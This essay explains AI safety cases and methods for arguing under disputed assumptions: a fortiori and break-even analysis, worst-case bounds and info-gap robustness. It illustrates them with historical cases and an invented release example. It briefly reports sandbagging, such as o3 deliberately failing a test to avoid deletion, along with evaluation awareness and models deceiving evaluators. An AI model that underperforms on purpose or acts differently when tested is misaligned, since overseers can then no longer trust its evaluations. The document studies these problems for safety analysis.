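# AI safety arguments that hold even if the critic's worst assumptions are granted

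## Safety cases and the assumptions critics dispute

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written them for decades. Since about 2024, researchers and AI developers have been trying to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A developer usually writes one when it is releasing a new model and has to explain why the chance of serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon, is low enough.

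Critics tend to dispute a safety case's factual premises. They argue that the model is more capable than the tests show, that it behaved well only because it recognized the tests, or that it had seen the answers in training. These disputes can continue long after the date of the release decision. The developer can instead accept the critic's assumption for the sake of argument and ask whether release would still be justified. Sometimes it would be, depending largely on what kind of argument the safety case makes.

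### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the top claim, for instance that the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. Arguments break that claim into smaller ones that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results, expert judgments and records of procedures, supports the smaller claims. The scope specifies the use that the case covers: who gets access, by what route, with which safeguards and for how long. A case for a chatbot behind a login does not cover the same model released as a free download. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

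The acceptable level of risk is a choice, and published examples differ widely. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample threshold of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a deployment, and gives thousands of deaths as one example of a catastrophe. If the deployment lasts about a year, that threshold is ten thousand times laxer than the sample figure from Buhl and colleagues.

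Safety cases began in British industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal start to the UK nuclear sector in 1965, some years after the Windscale reactor accident. In July 1988, 167 people died in the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in the North Sea. Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that compliance with detailed regulations had not been enough to ensure safety, and *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) credits the disaster with spreading safety cases through hazardous industries. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes the change as a shift of responsibility to operators, who had previously followed the regulator's code and now had to construct the argument for safety themselves. Britain's nuclear licences still require a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and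 Content of Safety Cases* (2022) asks for a clear "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence".

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and that critics accuse them of creating false assurance. Feakins and colleagues object more specifically that work on AI safety cases mostly starts once the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one check on those decisions. An AI safety case relies far more on tests of the finished product. If Feakins and colleagues are right, this also explains why doubts about testing weaken AI safety cases so much, since they have less other evidence to support them.

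Developers have so far treated safety cases more as a goal than as routine practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and treats full safety cases as something to build towards. Under the guidelines, according to 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member must write a dissent identifying weaknesses in the case, and the training team must answer it. No British law requires anything similar before a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of pre-release safety evidence and of independent verification among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

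### Inability and safeguards

The simplest argument a developer can make is that the model cannot do the harmful thing, which is called an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues set out its steps in their 2024 paper. A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that any model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. For the argument to hold, the model must still fail after the developer fine-tunes it on those tasks (trains it further to do well at them).

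Besides these measurements, the argument depends on three premises that are harder to measure: that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability later while in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates.

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that models were unable to cause serious harm, and expected this argument to weaken as models improved. In biology, it soon began to weaken. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

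Those companies needed a safeguards argument, which claims that barriers will prevent the harm even if the model could help cause it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for an imaginary developer. This developer accepts from the start that its assistant, with safeguards off, would give real help along some path to large-scale harm, so it cannot argue that the assistant is unable to help.

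Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get them answered despite refusal training, filters, identity checks and the threat of account bans, and the developer plots how many requests each member gets through against the hours spent. An "uplift model" uses those curves to estimate risk. Its other inputs include how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent and how much time novices are willing to spend. The model estimates the harm with and without the assistant and takes the difference. If that difference is below the threshold, the developer releases the assistant. The red team keeps testing after release because attackers will keep looking for new vulnerabilities.

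A safeguards argument still holds if the model is found to be dangerous, but it depends on tests being trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues (2025) assume, among other things, that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in deployment. Their argument also requires the red team to be more competent, on average, than the novices it stands in for.

The 2024 paper uses slightly different terms. Its "control" arguments are close to safeguards arguments, and it adds arguments from trustworthiness (the model could do harm but reliably won't) and from deference (credible AI advisers judge the system safe). Refusal training is hard to classify as either control or trustworthiness, because it is a barrier that consists of the model's own behaviour.

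### Three disputed assumptions

Testers see what a model did and infer what it can do. How closely the two match depends on elicitation, the effort to make a model show the most it can do in a test. Elicitation methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, and scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools and lets it retry). Clymer and colleagues conceded in 2024 that red teams will probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task. So a critic can suspect hidden capability without assuming that the model is scheming, because a large public with plenty of time may find better methods than a small team did before the deadline.

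A model might also deceive its evaluators by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates two forms of sandbagging, in which a model either hides a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions or holds back effort on safety work such as security review. Hiding a capability would ruin an inability argument. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 worked out the answers to a chemistry test and then failed it on purpose, because a hidden note threatened high scorers with deletion. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, need not lead to sandbagging, but it can still make evidence about behaviour unreliable. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes hazardous tasks for robot-controlling models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe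 in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

Contamination is the presence of test material in training data, which means that a score may reflect memory rather than ability. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies types of contamination by which countermeasure each one defeats. Memorizing a test of dangerous knowledge raises a model's score and makes it look more dangerous than it is, whereas memorizing a test of whether it refuses harmful requests makes it look safer than it is. Pointing out that a model has seen a test is therefore not an objection to release until the critic specifies which test it was and in which direction the score moved.

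### Granting an assumption without believing it

When a critic disputes a developer's claim that release is safe enough, the developer can try to refute the critic's assumption or concede it. To concede an assumption is to accept it for the sake of argument, without believing it. The developer then argues that release is safe enough even if the assumption is true. If release is also safe enough when the assumption is false, the conclusion holds whoever is right about the assumption. Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann, analysts at the RAND Corporation, developed this into a working method in the 1950s.

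Conceding a critic's assumption for the sake of argument is different from believing it. A developer that believed its model was deceiving the testers would have reason to stop and investigate, whatever its calculations showed about the release. Conceding the assumption does not change how likely the developer thinks it is. Similarly, if a safety case fails once the assumption is conceded, the failure shows that the case depends on the assumption being false, not that the model is dangerous. Someone then has to argue about whether the assumption is true.

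Published safety cases already grant critics' worst assumptions. The hypothetical developer in a 2025 safety case assumes that its model has dangerous capabilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites a 2024 safety case by Mikita Balesni and colleagues on AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals. Balesni and colleagues assume that the model is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developers', and decline to argue from alignment. They are not predicting that every model will be misaligned.

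Such misreadings are common enough that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote a post about them, *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). It separates half a dozen reasons for assuming the worst. The most important distinction for a release decision is between assuming the worst because an adversary is searching for the flaw and assuming it because a solution to the pessimistic case also works in easier ones.

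If an AI is adversarial, the worst case is close to what we should expect. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI will probably find something they miss. Devastating actions are a tiny share of all possible actions, but that doesn't protect us, because the AI isn't picking at random. Blocking most of its routes to such actions achieves little if one stays open.

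Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message. If someone objects that this is unrealistic, they can agree and still keep the assumption, because it is simple and a cipher that works under it also works in milder situations. A cipher that needs privacy to begin with is useless. A safety argument can concede a critic's pessimistic assumption for the same reasons, provided the assumption does not make the problem impossible. Shlegeris includes this condition in the reply he would give to someone who called such an assumption unrealistic.

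Until the day before writing, Shlegeris had confused the adversary with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step during training. Gradient descent may well produce a dangerous model if most of the models within its reach are dangerous, but it does not select models for being dangerous. If half of the reachable models were fine, the chance of a good outcome would be half, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are, not on whether one exists. The rest of the list is more miscellaneous and includes putting effort where it makes the most difference, preventing many unlikely failures one by one, and correcting for people's habitual optimism. Near the end, Shlegeris reports a suggestion from Mary Phuong that organizes the list better. Phuong asks when one should believe that things will go badly, and when one should merely focus on the cases where they do. Granting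 a critic's assumptions concerns only the second question.

The three disputed assumptions differ in whether they involve an adversary. Ordinary contamination is an accident of data collection, so its size and frequency are what matter. Weak elicitation is also an honest error by the testers, although people who later misuse the model will search hard for whatever the testers missed. A sandbagging model is itself the adversary. A developer that treats sandbagging as measurement error and adds a 20% safety margin to the score makes roughly the mistake that Shlegeris warns about, because a model that can choose its score can choose one low enough to defeat the margin.

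### A release decision with invented numbers

A small example shows what these assumptions do to a decision. All its numbers are invented, for easy arithmetic, and describe no real model. A developer can choose open release, in which anyone may use the model on the developer's servers, or vetted release, in which only screened organizations may, or it can withhold the model. (Publishing the model's weights would be another matter, since users could then strip out the safeguards.) The harm in a year is

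harm = serious attempts × *c* × *m*

where *c* is the chance that an attempt helped by the model succeeds, and *m* is the share of attempts that the safeguards miss. From its tests the developer estimates *c* at 0.02 and *m* at 0.05. It tolerates at most 1 unit of harm a year.

| Option | Serious attempts a year | Benefit (units) | Harm at the estimates (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
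| Vetted release | 5 | 4 | 0.005 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the estimated values, every option stays within the limit, but open release has the largest benefit and a tenfold margin, so the developer releases openly. The formula is much cruder than the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues because it ignores any attempts that good safeguards would discourage and any that would have succeeded without the model. However, it keeps the disputed quantities separate. Hidden capability means that *c* is too low. Deception can falsify *c*, *m* or both, and contamination distorts whichever number came from the leaked test.

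The textbook way to handle doubt about *c* is to calculate an expected value by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose one analyst keeps *m* at 0.05 and gives a 90% probability to *c* = 0.02 and 10% to *c* = 0.5. The average *c* is then 0.068 and the expected harm of open release is 0.34, which is acceptable. A more worried analyst splits the probability evenly between the same two values, gets an average of 0.26 and an expected harm of 1.3, and rejects open release. The test results can't be used to settle the disagreement, because the analysts disagree about how far to trust those results. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

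Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, does not use probabilities. Neither *c* nor *m* can exceed 1, so the worst harm is 100 units for open release, 5 for vetted release and 0 for withholding. If a unit of benefit cancels a unit of harm, the worst totals are −90, −1 and 0, so maximin still favors withholding. It would do so however reassuring the tests were, unless someone could strictly exclude a year in which the safeguards stop nothing and every attempt succeeds. A critic who may always name a worse case wins every time under this rule. A concession can therefore help the developer choose between the three options only if the developer specifies how much is being conceded.

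## A fortiori and break-even arguments

When a critic has put forward figures, the developer can concede them. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, taught this to Air Force officers in a course meant to make them more critical readers of military studies. People often think they disagree about a recommendation because they disagree about how well some equipment performs. Kahn and Mann observed that in many such cases, one side could accept the other's performance figures and still win. They called this an a fortiori argument, which shows that a conclusion holds in a harder case and so in every easier one.

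### Sixty million dollars' worth of shelters

Their example comes from a simplified nuclear war. One side has already spent $30 million each on area defenses, which attack bombers on the way in, on local defenses around its airfields, and on shelters at the airfields. It has another $60 million to spend. The analyst wants to put all of it into shelters (System A). Rivals want to put it all into local defenses (B), split it equally between local and area defenses (C), or put it all into area defenses (D). On the analyst's own figures, these shares of the force survive an enemy attack:

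| Attack | A: shelters | B: local | C: local and area | D: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66% | 58% | 65% | 68% |
| Medium | 38% | 28% | 34% | 32% |
| Large | 24% | 7% | 9% | 8% |

System A comes second against a small attack and first against the others, by a wide margin against the large one. But B's supporters think local defenses are 10% more effective than the analyst assumes, D's supporters think area defenses are, and C's supporters think both are. All three groups also think shelters are 10% less effective than the analyst assumes.

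Kahn and Mann therefore recalculated each comparison using the rival's own figures. B still lost to A whatever the size of the attack. C was about level with A in the small and medium attacks (67% to 66% in the small one) but far behind in the large one. The supporters of B and C had said they preferred their systems because of their views about performance, but those views do not lead to their recommendations.

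D's supporters had a better case. On their figures, 70% of the force survives a small attack under D and 65% under A, so someone who is sure that only small attacks will happen can reasonably stay with D. Kahn and Mann wanted D's supporters only to agree not to rely on a large attack never happening, and did not try to persuade them that one is likely. A leaves about 7% fewer survivors than D after the small attack and roughly three times as many after the large one. If D's supporters still refuse, and the analyst cannot show that their figures are wrong, the analyst cannot convince them. The memorandum adds that the analyst may be the one who is mistaken.

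Sometimes conceding all of a rival's figures would make the rival's system look better. The analyst can then use break-even analysis, which works out what value a disputed quantity must have for the two systems to perform equally well, and ask the audience whether that value is optimistic or pessimistic. In the example, D's supporters need this analysis to find out how good area defenses would have to be for D to match A in a large attack. Kahn and Mann plotted the break-even line against the efficiency of the area defenses and of the shelters. In their model, shelter efficiency happened not to affect the line, so only the efficiency of the area defenses was left to dispute. They also drew curves showing what D would need to do nearly as well as A.

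They thought skill with these two techniques did more than anything else to "separate the professionals from the amateurs". A good analyst gives quite pessimistic values to as many assumptions as possible without overturning the recommendation. That leaves a short list of assumptions that need reasonable values, and an audience that accepts the list has to accept the recommendation. The analyst first works out what to recommend, then does a second round of work to produce the comparisons that would convince a hostile but intelligent audience.

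Which values count as pessimistic depends on the opponent. Kahn and Mann mark shelters down when arguing against B, C and D, but they would have marked shelters up and the other defenses down against a rival who wanted to spend the entire $150 million on shelters. Their example also concedes only 10%, which is fairly easy to grant, whereas a critic of an AI release may think that the developer's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

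### What the argument takes for granted

Lawyers often argue a fortiori, mostly without stating the premises. The legal philosopher d'Almeida's *Arguing a fortiori* (2017) reconstructs these premises from an everyday example, in which a speaker says that a friend does not touch cider, so he will certainly refuse whisky. The argument assumes that there is some level of alcohol at or above which the friend refuses any drink, and that cider reaches that level. Whisky is stronger than cider, so it reaches that level too, and the friend will refuse it. Without these premises, the friend's refusal of cider does not prove that he will refuse whisky. He may object to cider because it is made from fruit, and be quite happy to drink whisky.

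A friend who refuses cider because he is a teetotaller will also refuse whisky, but as d'Almeida points out, this is not an a fortiori argument, because it does not depend on comparing the two drinks. Similarly, withholding a model is safe however capable the model is, because there are no attempts to misuse it. A fortiori arguments apply when the disputed quantity does matter but the conclusion holds anyway.

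For a safety case, the scale is usually some measure of danger. In the release example it is the success rate *c*. Write H(*c*) for the yearly harm at a given *c*, and suppose that the developer tolerates harm up to a limit L. If H never falls as *c* rises, and *c* cannot exceed some maximum, then

H(maximum *c*) ≤ L implies H(*c*) ≤ L for every possible *c*.

The method is attractive under deep uncertainty because the developer does not need to know *c*, or even have a probability distribution for it. The method rests on three premises that are easy to leave unstated.

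One assumption is that harm never falls as capability rises. This is true in the invented formula because harm is a product of numbers that cannot be negative. But real models may cause some harms more often when they are less capable. A model that gives confident but wrong instructions for handling a toxic chemical could injure more of its users than a model that knows the subject. If the developer's limit covers accidents as well as attacks, showing that the most capable model stays within it does not show that a less capable one does.

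The conceded quantity must also have a maximum. For *c* it is 1, but other quantities have no upper limit. The formula counts every successful attempt as one unit of harm, but a more capable model might help people do something worse, and there is no obvious limit to the size of a successful attack. A developer that concedes *c* = 1 has conceded that all attempts succeed, but not that they might do more harm than it assumed.

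Lastly, the argument requires everything else to stay fixed while *c* changes. If people hear that a model is very good at helping attackers, more of them may try to use it that way. A more capable model may also be better at helping them get past the safeguards, which would raise the miss rate *m*. Hodges and Pyles (1990), in *Onward Through the Fog*, criticized policy analyses for leaving out crucial sources of uncertainty and the ability of systems to respond to the unexpected, and argued that this biases the results throughout. Leaving out a source of danger makes a plan look safer than it is, while leaving out the ability to respond, such as by withdrawing a model after the first incident, can make it look more dangerous.

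### Conceding capability in the release example

In the release example, the limit is 1 unit of harm a year, and the estimates are 0.02 for *c* and 0.05 for *m*. If a critic thinks the model is far more capable than the tests show, the developer can grant *c* = 1. Vetted release then causes 5 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.25 units and still passes, while open release causes 100 × 1 × 0.05 = 5 units and fails. Another critic might accept the capability tests but expect attackers to defeat every safeguard, and the developer can concede that too.

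| Concession | Harm from open release | Harm from vetted release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Every attempt that gets through succeeds (*c* = 1) | 5 | 0.25 |
| The safeguards stop nothing (*m* = 1) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Both | 100 | 5 |

Vetted release stays within the limit if the developer makes either concession alone, but not if it makes both. Open release exceeds the limit if the developer makes even one, so its supporters have to rely on break-even analysis. With *m* at 0.05, open release stays within the limit as long as *c* is at most 0.2, ten times the estimate. Supporters can ask the critic whether better prompting or more patient users would raise the success rate tenfold. They might win that argument, but they would need evidence about capability, which the critic distrusts.

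Under vetted release, the argument depends on *m*. With *c* at 1, the release passes as long as *m* is at most 0.2, four times the estimate. Four is a smaller margin than ten, but it applies to a different number, for which the developer may have better evidence. When every attempt that gets through succeeds, harm equals the number of attempts that get through. The developer therefore has to convince people that, on average, no more than one serious attempt a year will get past both the customer screening and the safeguards. By the developer's own estimates, one will do so every four years.

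Break-even values are easy to misread because each one holds only if the other number is correct. The tenfold margin on *c* requires *m* to be 0.05. If *m* is 0.1, open release fails once *c* exceeds 0.1. The limit applies to the product of the two numbers, which must not exceed 0.01 for open release or 0.2 for vetted release. Suppose that both of the developer's estimates are too low by a factor of four, so that *c* is 0.08 and *m* is 0.2. Each number is below its own break-even value for open release (0.2 for *c* and 0.5 for *m*, calculated with the other number at its estimate), but the harm is 1.6 units and open release fails. The problem is worse if granting an assumption about one number also discredits the evidence for the other.

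The argument from *c* = 1 shows that vetted release is tolerable, which answers a critic who wants to withhold the model, but it does not also show that vetted release is the best choice. Assuming a high *c* concedes nothing to a colleague who wants open release, because that colleague believes *c* is low. If the estimate is right, open release stays well within the limit and brings more benefit. Like the analyst arguing with D's supporters, the developer can then reply that giving up 6 units of benefit protects against the possibility that *c* is above 0.2, and that this can be worthwhile even if so high a *c* is unlikely. Whether the protection justifies the lost benefit is a real disagreement, and conceding figures will not settle it.

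### Cheap margins and the worst possible case

Kahn and Mann learned these ideas partly from Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND analyst. His *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958) described how an analyst can sometimes create an a fortiori argument by changing the system. In a study of bomb damage to an airfield, it matters whether a long enough stretch of runway survives and whether planes can still reach it along a taxiway. Checking every route in thousands of simulated bombings could have cost too much. But taxiways are cheap. With enough extra ones, it is very unlikely that a usable stretch survives but can't be reached, so the analyst doesn't need to check the routes.

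Vetting customers similarly makes *c* irrelevant to whether the harm from a release is tolerable, provided that the estimates of attempts and safeguards hold. But it gives up more than half the benefit of open release. Better safeguards might be a better option. If the developer could cut *m* from 0.05 to 0.01, open release would cause exactly 1 unit of harm at *c* = 1 and would just pass.

Wohlstetter also based a fortiori arguments on deliberately narrow measures. Counting only the bombers that survive an attack on the ground ignores what the bombers are for. The comparison can still be fair if the system that does better on this count would win by more when everything else was included, but the analyst has to check that it would. Bombers kept in pieces under concrete in Antarctica would score very well on ground survival but be useless in a war. Harm is a similarly narrow measure of a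 release decision, because withholding can never do worse than releasing on harm alone.

The advice on opponents was to avoid assuming they have unlimited resources, because that makes every problem insoluble. Analysts should estimate the opponent's limits and look for the level of opponent capability at which their own strategy fails, since there always is one. This is break-even analysis again, with the opponent's strength as the unknown.

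Wohlstetter distrusted attempts to plan for the worst possible case, partly because it is so hard to say what that is. An Air Force planner who worries about losing overseas bases can also imagine losing the ones in Canada, Maine and even Omaha. Preparing only for the worst can also mean doing much less well when the worst doesn't happen. In a made-up comparison that Wohlstetter borrowed from the economist Charles Hitch, bombers that depend on overseas bases destroy 100 targets if the bases are available and 20 if they are not, while long-range bombers based in the United States destroy 50 either way. If the chance of keeping the bases is 90%, the first force destroys 92 targets on average, but a planner who follows maximin chooses the second and expects 50. Wohlstetter thought neither force was a good choice and preferred to design one that does reasonably well whether or not the bases are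 available. RAND researchers later built this aim into a method called robust decision making.

### The small leak at Three Mile Island

American reactor safety in the 1970s relied heavily on planning for the hardest case. Designers had to show that emergency cooling would protect the reactor core even if the largest pipe in the cooling system broke completely. A plant that could survive this should also survive any smaller leak. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, causing a smaller leak of cooling water, and about half of one reactor's core melted.

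The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, thought that planning for the largest break was part of the reason. In its October 1979 report, it concluded that regulators and the industry had become preoccupied with large breaks and assumed that if they could control those, they need not worry much about lesser accidents. But a small leak develops slowly, which gives people time to intervene and to make mistakes, whereas a large break develops so quickly that machines have to respond by themselves.

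The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started automatically. The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, so the water level in the tank rose even as the system lost water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the tank. They took the high level to mean that there was plenty of water and cut back the emergency flow. Their training simulator could not reproduce a rising level together with falling pressure. The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if they had left the pumps running.

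The a fortiori argument was sound for the equipment, since pumps built for the largest break could supply enough water for the small leak. It failed because the operators' behavior changed with the size of the leak. When their decisions affect the outcome, a smaller leak can do more damage than a larger one that the machines handle alone.

*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. Most investigators blamed a combination of equipment malfunctions, inadequate operator training, poor designs, and inadequate operating and emergency procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

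There had been specific warnings about small leaks as well. The government's *Reactor Safety Study* had found in 1975 that they contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency flow, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors then urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had still not done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island more than a year later. The emphasis on large breaks is therefore a better explanation for why people did not act on what they knew about small leaks than for any lack of knowledge.

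A developer that argues from *c* = 1 could make a similar mistake. If a model were obviously dangerous, the developer's staff would watch the accounts closely and shut down access at the first sign of trouble. They might do neither for a model that seemed only moderately capable. If the argument at *c* = 1 depends on these precautions, it does not cover intermediate values of *c*, which the developer has to analyze separately.

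### Smoking, and what the data leave out

Statisticians have used the same kind of reasoning to deal with unmeasured causes. By the late 1950s, several large studies had found that cigarette smokers were much more likely than nonsmokers to get lung cancer. R. A. Fisher, the leading statistician of the time, objected that smoking itself might be harmless, because certain genes might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to the disease.

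Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959) by granting that such a hidden cause might exist and might be as powerful as anyone liked. Suppose that smoking does nothing, that a share *p* of smokers and a smaller share *q* of nonsmokers carry the hidden cause, and that carriers are *r* times as likely as other people to get lung cancer. The risk for smokers divided by the risk for nonsmokers is then

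(1 + *p*(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*r* − 1)).

As *r* grows, this ratio rises towards *p*/*q* but never exceeds it. Smokers had about nine times the risk of nonsmokers. To explain that, the hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, however strong its effect. Even if every smoker had it, at most one nonsmoker in nine could. Fisher had evidence from twins that genes influence smoking, but no evidence of anything close to a ninefold difference.

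In Kahn and Mann's terms, Cornfield and colleagues set one assumption, the strength of the hidden cause, as pessimistically as possible and calculated the break-even value of another. If the hidden cause is weaker than they assumed, the second value must be even higher for the critic to be right. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding's *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017) proposed reporting how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the observed association if it were linked equally strongly to the exposure and the disease. For a ninefold risk, each link would need a risk ratio of about 17.5.

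The argument works so well because smoking has an enormous effect. If smokers had only 1.3 times the risk of nonsmokers, a very powerful hidden cause could explain the difference by being only 1.3 times as common among smokers, and nobody could rule that out. A fortiori arguments need a large margin, and most effects that researchers study do not have one.

*Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), by the economist Charles Manski, works out what studies can show about a treatment if a critic may assume anything about the outcomes missing from the data. Researchers see how each person fares either with the treatment or without it, but never both. Suppose that the outcome is either success or failure. Before any data come in, the treatment might change the success rate by anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. Researchers know the results for the people who took the treatment,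 but if everyone had taken it, the others might all have succeeded or all have failed. The success rate without treatment is uncertain in the same way. Together, these two gaps leave a range of possible effects exactly 100 points wide, half the original range, and it always includes zero. Without assumptions about the missing outcomes, no study, however large, can show that the treatment does any good.

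To draw more informative conclusions, researchers have to make stronger assumptions, for instance that people who chose the treatment resemble those who did not. Manski later used the term "law of decreasing credibility" for the principle that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. Nearly everyone accepts conclusions based on weak assumptions, but those conclusions are often not useful.

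The same trade-off appears when a critic rejects part of a safety test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a critic of vetted release rejects 30% of the red team's attempts as worthless evidence, and that 5% of the remaining attempts got past the safeguards. If anywhere from none to all of the rejected attempts could have succeeded in a valid test, *m* lies between 0.035 and 0.335. With *c* at 1, vetted release causes between 0.175 and 1.675 units of harm. This range includes the limit, so it doesn't show whether vetted release passes. The developer could assume that valid versions of the rejected attempts would have succeeded at most four times as often as the rest. Then *m* is at most 0.095, the harm is at most 0.475, and vetted release passes, but only for people who accept the assumption. Alternatively, the developer can calculate the success rate at which vetted release would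 fail. It fails only if more than 55% of the rejected attempts would have succeeded, which is eleven times the rate in the attempts the critic accepts, and the critic can judge whether that is plausible.

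## Info-gap robustness

Each break-even value in the release example comes from changing one number while keeping the other at its estimate, but both estimates could easily be wrong at once. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory, a method for measuring how wrong all the estimates can be together before a decision stops being acceptable. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an info-gap as a disparity between "what is known, and what needs to be known" for a reliable decision.

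The method is meant for people who cannot supply probabilities. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) traces one possible reason to the economist Shackle and the philosopher Popper: people act on what they know, and nobody knows today what people will discover tomorrow, so nobody can fully predict how people will behave tomorrow. A new trick for getting past a model's safeguards would be a discovery of this kind.

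### From three inputs to a robustness value

The analyst starts with a system model, a formula for the outcome of each option given the uncertain quantities. In the release example, this is the harm formula. The analyst also needs a performance requirement, such as harm of at most 1 unit a year. Ben-Haim uses the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" for seeking a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

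The remaining input is a model of the uncertainty. The analyst writes down a best estimate and surrounds it with nested sets of possible values. A number α, the horizon of uncertainty, controls their size. At α = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and it expands as α grows. The analyst does not say which values inside a set are more likely, or how large α really is. There is usually no largest set, though a definition can impose one, as when a probability cannot exceed 1.

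The output is the robustness of each option, meaning the largest horizon of uncertainty at which the option still meets the requirement in the worst case. If H(*q*, *u*) is the harm from option *q* when the uncertain quantities have the values *u*, U(α) is the set of size α, and L is the tolerated harm, then

robustness of *q* = the largest α ≥ 0 such that H(*q*, *u*) ≤ L for every *u* in U(α).

Ben-Haim prefers the option with the largest robustness.

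The uncertain thing need not be a number. Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, analyzed a case based on a real site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A known mass of contaminant has spilled above an aquifer that supplies drinking water, and the laboratory must decide what fraction to dig out. Digging is expensive and exposes workers to the contaminant. But nobody knows how fast the rest will reach the aquifer, because that depends on future rain and snowmelt.

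Harp and Vesselinov started from a reasonable curve for the flow of contaminant over time. They measured how far any other curve was from it by adding up the squared differences and dividing by the total for the original curve. A set of a given size therefore includes curves with one large surge and curves with many small ones. The robustness of removing a given fraction of the contaminant is the legal limit on concentration minus the predicted concentration, divided by a measure of how strongly errors in the flow affect the water at the monitoring point. They calculated this for every moment and kept the lowest value, since the water must meet the standard at all times.

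Ben-Haim also defines a converse measure, opportuneness, as the smallest horizon at which a much better outcome than expected becomes possible, though not guaranteed. Suppose *c* and *m* may also lie below their estimates by a fraction α, and the developer would be delighted if open release caused only 0.025 units of harm. Both would have to be half their estimates, so the opportuneness value is 0.5. Lower values are better. Where safety is at stake, Ben-Haim expects analysts to look mainly at robustness and to use opportuneness for purposes such as breaking ties.

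### Robustness in the release example

Let the success rate *c* and the miss rate *m* each exceed their estimates by up to a fraction α. The worst case at any horizon is the one in which both are as high as possible, so that *c* = 0.02(1 + α) and *m* = 0.05(1 + α). The harm is then

open release: 0.1(1 + α)²

vetted release: 0.005(1 + α)²

With a limit of 1 unit, open release passes as long as (1 + α)² is at most 10, so its robustness is √10 − 1, or about 2.2. The robustness of vetted release is √200 − 1, or about 13.1. Both *c* and *m* can therefore be about 3.2 times their estimates under open release and 14.1 times under vetted release. Open release had a tenfold margin on *c* when *m* was fixed, but this shrinks to about threefold when *m* can be wrong by the same factor. The fourfold error in both numbers that made open release fail earlier corresponds to α = 3, which is above the robustness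 of open release and well below that of vetted release.

Robustness depends heavily on what the developer requires. If the limit were 0.1 units, exactly the harm that the developer predicts from open release, open release would have no robustness, because any underestimate of the harm would put it over the limit. Likewise, any option has no robustness if the analyst requires it to do as well as predicted. This is Ben-Haim's main objection to choosing whichever option the model predicts will do best.

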